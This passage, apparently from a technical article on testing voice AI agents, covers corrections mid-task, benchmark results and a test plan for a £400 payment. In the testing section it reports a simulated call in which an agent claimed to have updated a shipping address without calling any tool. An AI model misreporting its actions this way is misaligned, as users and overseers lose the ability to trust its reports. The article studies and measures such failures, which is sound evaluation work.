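| Account to pay from | Joint account | Not settled, because the preference covers only Dan |
| Text message after payment | To Dan | To Dana |
| Reference | Not yet given | Not yet given |

An agent that changed only the name might pay Dana from the wrong account, or send Dan a text about money he never received. After updating the details, the agent can say, "To Dana. Which account should it come from?" When the customer answers "mine", the agent returns to the interrupted step and asks for the reference. The agent needn't repeat the amount yet, because the customer heard it and didn't change it.

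The customer hasn't yet approved the payment to anyone, so one explicit confirmation at the end is enough. It should give all the important details, even the unchanged ones: "Shall I send four hundred pounds from your own account to Dana?"

If the customer says "mm-hm" after "four hundred pounds", the agent plays the rest of the question and waits for an answer. If they say "yes" at the same point, they haven't heard the account or the payee, so the agent asks again.

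## Testing whether corrections reach the action

A test of corrections should end by checking the outside system, because an agent can acknowledge a correction without carrying it out. An agent that replies "To Dana. Which account should it come from?" has heard the correction, but the tester still needs to check that the bank's records show one payment of £400 to Dana and none to Dan. In one simulated call run by Ray and colleagues, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool.

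Users' preference for a voice agent doesn't show that it took the right action either. Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, a leaderboard of speech-to-speech models, includes trials in which people carry out the same task, such as booking a dental appointment, with two unnamed models and say which they prefer. As of late November 2026, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ranked first for preference but made the right final tool calls in only 74.6% of conversations. Grok Voice 3.0 ranked slightly lower for preference but made the right calls in 94.8%.

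A test needs to check both the outside system's final state and a log of every action it carried out. Checking only the agent's final call can miss harm from earlier calls. If an agent books a table for eight, hears "no, seven" and books another for seven, its final call is correct, but the customer has two tables. If the agent then cancels the first table, the restaurant's records end up right, but the customer may owe a cancellation fee that a check of the final state alone can miss.

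### What published evaluations check

Negi and colleagues reviewed 136 works on real-time voice agents published up to 2 October 2026, including 91 evaluations. Only 13 of the 91 checked external state or a trace of executed actions, and 10 of those 13 relied on a simulated caller or environment. Of the 21 benchmarks concerned with task outcomes, only five used real human speech. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 was the only one of those five that executed its tool calls, and it used mock tools.

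The count of 13 may be slightly low, because the survey records only what each paper reports. An AI assistant also drafted many of the classifications, and one author accepted them without a second reviewer. But the pattern holds among the 31 peer-reviewed evaluations, of which three checked state or traces.

Negi and colleagues propose a minimum reporting standard called TRG (timing, recovery and grounded outcome). A fourth item applies when more than two people take part.

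| Item | What a report must state | Applied to the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The delay, its start and end points, and how long the slowest cases took, or that nobody measured them | Seconds from the end of "Dana" to the commit point |
| Recovery | What the disruption was, and whether the conversation and the task both recovered | Whether the held call changed from Dan to Dana |
| Grounded outcome | Outside evidence that the authorised result occurred or, if no action was right, that nothing changed | The bank's record of payments |
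| Multiparty conduct | Whether the agent spoke, stayed silent and acted only as authorised | Whether a bystander's "yes" released the money |

TRG sets no pass mark, so a system that performs poorly can still comply by reporting its results in full. Negi and colleagues applied it to reports on Moshi, NVIDIA's VoiceChat and the system by Hu and colleagues that delays its tool calls with a spoken phrase. Hu's report came closest to meeting the standard. It gave a task completion rate of 57.3%, which the benchmark defines by database state, and separately a barge-in accuracy of 99%. However, neither figure measures what happened to a task when someone interrupted it. The other two reports have the same gap. Ten more reports, chosen at random, also fell short of the standard, and none verified external state.

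Two newer benchmarks are closer to what designers need. According to He and colleagues, APEX-Voice tests whether agents follow corrections and changes in authorisation during professional tasks, and VAmoS Bench checks whether an agent's spoken claims match its tools' results.

### What τ-Voice measures

τ-Voice is one of the benchmarks that do check a database. Its 278 customer-service tasks comprise 114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecoms. A test call runs like this:

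1. GPT-4.1 plays the customer and writes each line. A speech synthesiser reads it in one of seven voices.
2. The simulator adds sound effects and phone-line distortion, depending on the test condition.
3. The caller and the agent exchange audio in slices of 200 milliseconds, so they can talk at the same time. The simulated clock stops while GPT-4.1 composes a line.
4. After the call, code compares the database with the correct end state. A language model checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

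In the clean condition, callers have American accents and never interrupt, and there is no background noise. The realistic condition adds varied accents, noise, lost audio, coughs, interruptions, backchannels and remarks to other people. The table gives results for the models Ray and colleagues tested in their March 2026 paper. The last four columns show results from the realistic condition.

| Provider | Tasks passed, clean | Tasks passed, realistic | Average delay | Responded when it should | Cut in on the caller | Ignored what it should ignore |
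|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% | 1.14 seconds | 69% | 21% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 0.90 seconds | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 1.15 seconds | 83% | 84% | 57% |

For comparison, GPT-5 passed 85% of the same tasks in text. Among the voice models, OpenAI's was the quickest and always responded, but it also responded to nearly every cough, backchannel and aside. Google's was moderately selective but failed to respond to almost a third of callers' turns. xAI's passed the most tasks even though it cut in on callers 84 times per 100 turns, which shows that good turn-taking and correct records are separate achievements.

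Accents lowered the pass rate in retail by 10 percentage points on average, more than noise or turn-taking did. The drop was 18 points for xAI and one point for Google. A bank that chose xAI's model based on its overall score might have given customers with some accents much worse service.

These scores are weak evidence of how well agents handle corrections. Some retail customers change their minds, but the results don't separate their calls from the rest. Many calls failed earlier, when the agent got the caller's name or email address wrong and couldn't verify the account. The tools also return results instantly, so there is no time for a correction to stop a payment in progress.

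### Later scores

Scores have risen quickly since March. In an article on the website of Sierra, which developed τ-Voice, Ray and colleagues report that the best score rose from 30% for OpenAI's August 2025 model to 67% for an xAI model released in April 2026. GPT-Live-1 scored 84.7% on the English tasks, according to He and colleagues, who cite Sierra's leaderboard as of 30 October. Sierra's article predates GPT-Live-1, so it can't be used to check that figure. OpenAI said in September that GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra as its backend, ranked first.

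In its own tests on version 2.0 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-Live-1 with Astra at 74.5%, behind Phonic 1 at 79.9% and ahead of Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. With the cheaper Sol as its backend, GPT-Live-1 scored 59.3%. For GPT-Live-1, the simulated caller had to respond in real time, and the voice model received extra instructions about delegating work. The other models had the standard caller and only the shared instructions.

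The tasks have also changed. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems with 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original text benchmark, including wrong answer keys. Sierra's later *𝜏³-Bench* includes fixes to the airline, retail and telecoms tasks. The rise from 38% to 84.7% is therefore only a rough measure of progress. But Artificial Analysis's own tests, which used the standard caller throughout, show a real improvement, from 38.8% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 to 71.6% for Grok Voice 3.0.

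### Whether the new value replaces the old one

DuplexLedger and EchoChain test more directly what agents do with changed information. Li and colleagues built DuplexLedger from 1,094 synthetic sessions in Chinese and English, each with two questions about details the user had revised. They also measured how often a model stopped talking within 0.8 seconds of an interruption, and how often it treated an irrelevant detail as fact.

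| Model | Stopped within 0.8 seconds | Gave the latest value | Adopted an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lychee-FD | 90.1% | 25.5% | 48.2% |
| Moshi | 60.8% | 2.2% | 44.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 55.7% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Freeze-Omni | 45.8% | 11.6% | 65.9% |
| PersonaPlex | 16.4% | 5.9% | 79.7% |

Lychee-FD stopped promptly nine times out of ten but gave the latest value only about a quarter of the time. A customer who said "no, to Dana" and heard it stop could reasonably think the correction had worked.

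The average needs to be broken down because it can hide how a system performs when users interrupt. When Li and colleagues added a ledger to MiniCPM-o 4.5, the share of correct latest values roughly doubled overall, but in sessions where the user interrupted, it fell from 3.85% to 2.88%. Those percentages are consistent with a drop from four correct answers to three out of 104, which is too small to show harm but gives no sign that the ledger helped with interruptions.

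In Modi and colleagues' EchoChain tests, Grok met 85.5% of the individual requirements but met all of them in fewer than half of the conversations. Gemini Live 2.5 met 64.8% of the requirements, and met all of them in 16.5% of the conversations. An agent that changed the payee's name but kept Dan's bank details would also meet most of its requirements, so a payment test should give no partial credit.

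EchoChain judges only what a model says. The instructions for its simulated user rule out bookings, purchases and messages, so a pass doesn't establish that the model would take the right action.

### How a good score can hide a failed correction

Most calls contain no late correction, so how an agent handles one has little effect on its completion rate. Suppose two agents each take 1,000 calls, 50 of which include a correction.

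| | Completed without a correction | Completed with a correction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 855 of 950 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 87.5% |
| Agent B | 874 of 950 (92%) | 0 of 50 | 87.4% |

Agent B never gets a correction right, yet it scores almost the same as Agent A. GPT-Live, a real system, shows the same gap. It reportedly scored 84.7% on τ-Voice, but it correctly left out the result of a withdrawn request in only 40% of the relevant Joi-Bench-Task cases.

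Ranking agents by latency alone can put a failing agent first. In the first timeline of the payment to Dana, the faster agent paid Dan instead.

### A test plan

A developer can test corrections with a stand-in for the bank or booking system that accepts, delays, cancels and records requests as the real one would. The delay matters most, because a correction can't interrupt a tool that finishes instantly. The test should cover all 24 combinations of the six repair positions and the four classes of action. For the three classes that change something, third position repair should be tested both before and after the commit point, which brings the total to 27.

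For the £400 payment, the tests would look like this:

| Repair position | What the caller does | What the bank's records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | Says "to Dan, no, to Dana" | One payment, to Dana |
| Transition space | Says "to Dan", pauses for 0.5 or 2 seconds, then says "to Dana" | One payment, to Dana |
| After a backchannel | Waits for the agent's "mm-hm", then says "I mean Dana" | One payment, to Dana |
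| Listener's next turn | Answers "Dan or Dana?" after a delay | Nothing before the answer, then one payment to Dana |
| Third position, before the commit point | Says "yes" to Dan, then "no, to Dana" while the bank is checking the payment | A cancelled payment to Dan, and one to Dana after a new "yes" |
| Third position, after the commit point | Says the same thing a second later | A payment to Dan, and nothing to Dana until the customer decides |
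| Fourth position | Lets "Dan" pass, then asks for the reference "Happy birthday Dana" | Nothing until the agent has checked the payee |

The caller should time each late correction by the tool's progress, as in Joi-Bench-Task, because a correction scheduled by the clock could arrive before the payment has started if the agent spends longer than expected asking about the account. The developer should also spread the corrections across the last second before the commit point, where small differences in detection time determine the outcome.

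An agent that never pays anyone would avoid every wrong payment, and one that cancels at any sound would catch every correction it could. Testing should therefore include control calls in which the caller corrects nothing, to reveal both faults. The payment should go through when there is no interruption, when the caller says "mm-hm" over the agent, and when a bystander talks about dinner. If a bystander says "yes, do it" when the agent asks for confirmation, the payment should wait for the caller to confirm.

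The developer then needs five measures, each with its own denominator:

| Measure | What counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Missed correction | The old request took effect although the correction came early enough to stop it, or the new value never replaced the old one | Calls with a correction |
| False suspension | A harmless sound cancelled the action, or held it for longer than the design allows | Calls with a backchannel or unrelated speech |
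| Duplicate action | The system acted more than once on one decision | All calls |
| False report | The agent's words contradicted the records or left out a failed cancellation | All calls |
| Added delay | Extra time to the commit point compared with the same agent without the protections | Calls without a correction |

Before calculating any of these measures, the developer should confirm from the recording that the planned event happened. Otherwise, an agent that stays silent could appear to handle every interruption well. DuplexLedger could test an interruption only when the model was speaking, and with Moshi just 44.6% of its planned challenges took place.

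### How many calls are enough

The earlier rule of thumb for a run without errors, 3/*n*, approximates an exact calculation. An agent with a failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* independent calls without a failure. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If 300 calls produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If a bank handled 100,000 transfers a month and customers corrected 2% of them, a 1% failure rate would still mean 20 transfers going wrong each month.

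A single failure in 300 calls raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. To get back below 1%, the developer would need about 475 calls in total with no other failure. Fixing the bug doesn't justify dropping the failed call from the count, because the changed agent needs a fresh run.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Playing one recording 300 times mostly tests whether the agent can handle that recording. Even 30 people making ten calls each provide less information than 300 people making one each, because someone the agent misunderstands once will probably be misunderstood again. If the correlation between calls by the same person is 0.1, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 300 calls then provide about as much information as 158 independent calls, and if none fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.9%.

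The developer can make most of the test calls where mistakes would do the most harm. For example, 300 calls for each of the seven payment tests and 50 for each of the other 20 combinations add up to 3,100. If 50 calls produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 5.8%, which may be acceptable for songs and searches. Adding four sets of 300 control calls brings the total to 4,300. At three minutes a call and OpenAI's price of $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1's voice layer, that would cost about $645, plus the cost of the backend model and the simulated caller.

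### What simulated callers cannot show

Synthetic speech can now sound convincing. Modi and colleagues asked listeners to compare cloned voices with recordings of the same actors, and the listeners preferred the clone in 97 ratings, the recording in 92 and neither in 51. The callers' behaviour is the weaker part of the simulation.

Their timing is one problem. By default, τ-Voice's caller considers interrupting only once every two seconds, which is longer than the customer has to stop the payment to Dan. After finishing a turn, it stays silent for five seconds before speaking again unprompted, so it wouldn't add "to Dana" after half a second. EchoChain's interruptions come at a controlled moment, but the simulator writes them before it has the agent's reply, so they can introduce a new budget or a forgotten allergy but can't respond to the agent saying the wrong name.

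Simulated callers are also too attentive. The one in τ-Voice reads the agent's transcript, so it never mishears, and Ray and colleagues describe it as more patient than real users, with perfect memory. Real callers to RoomLine at first did not correct about half of its wrong implicit confirmations. A simulated caller that objects to every error will make an announcement with a hold window look far safer than it is.

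Simulated callers also make mistakes. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls and blamed the simulated caller for 14 of them. A developer should listen to every failure, and to a sample of the passes, before drawing conclusions about the agent.

Real people can then use the same stand-in bank with pretend money. They should get a situation and a goal instead of a script, so that they choose their own words. In some calls, the application can put the wrong payee in the agent's question or announcement, and the developer can tell participants about this afterwards. Those calls show how many people notice, how long they take to object, and whether the objection stops the payment. The developer can feed the measured timings back into the simulator and use them to set the hold window.

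Participants should include people with the accents the service will encounter, second-language speakers and people who stutter. Some should call from a speakerphone, a busy street or a room with a television on. Testers should report results by group, because 300 calls without a failure could include only 30 from people who stutter. With so few calls, a failure rate of up to 9.5% would still be plausible for that group. Published results can be just as uncertain. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, one Qwen model's task success rate of 81.7% has a 95% interval from 70.1% to 89.4%.

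Recordings from these sessions let the developer repeat part of the test without live callers whenever the model changes. They work for corrections within a turn or just after it, because the customer's words don't depend on what the agent says. A recorded "no, I said Dana" makes sense only if the new model makes the same mistake at the same moment, so later corrections need live callers each time.
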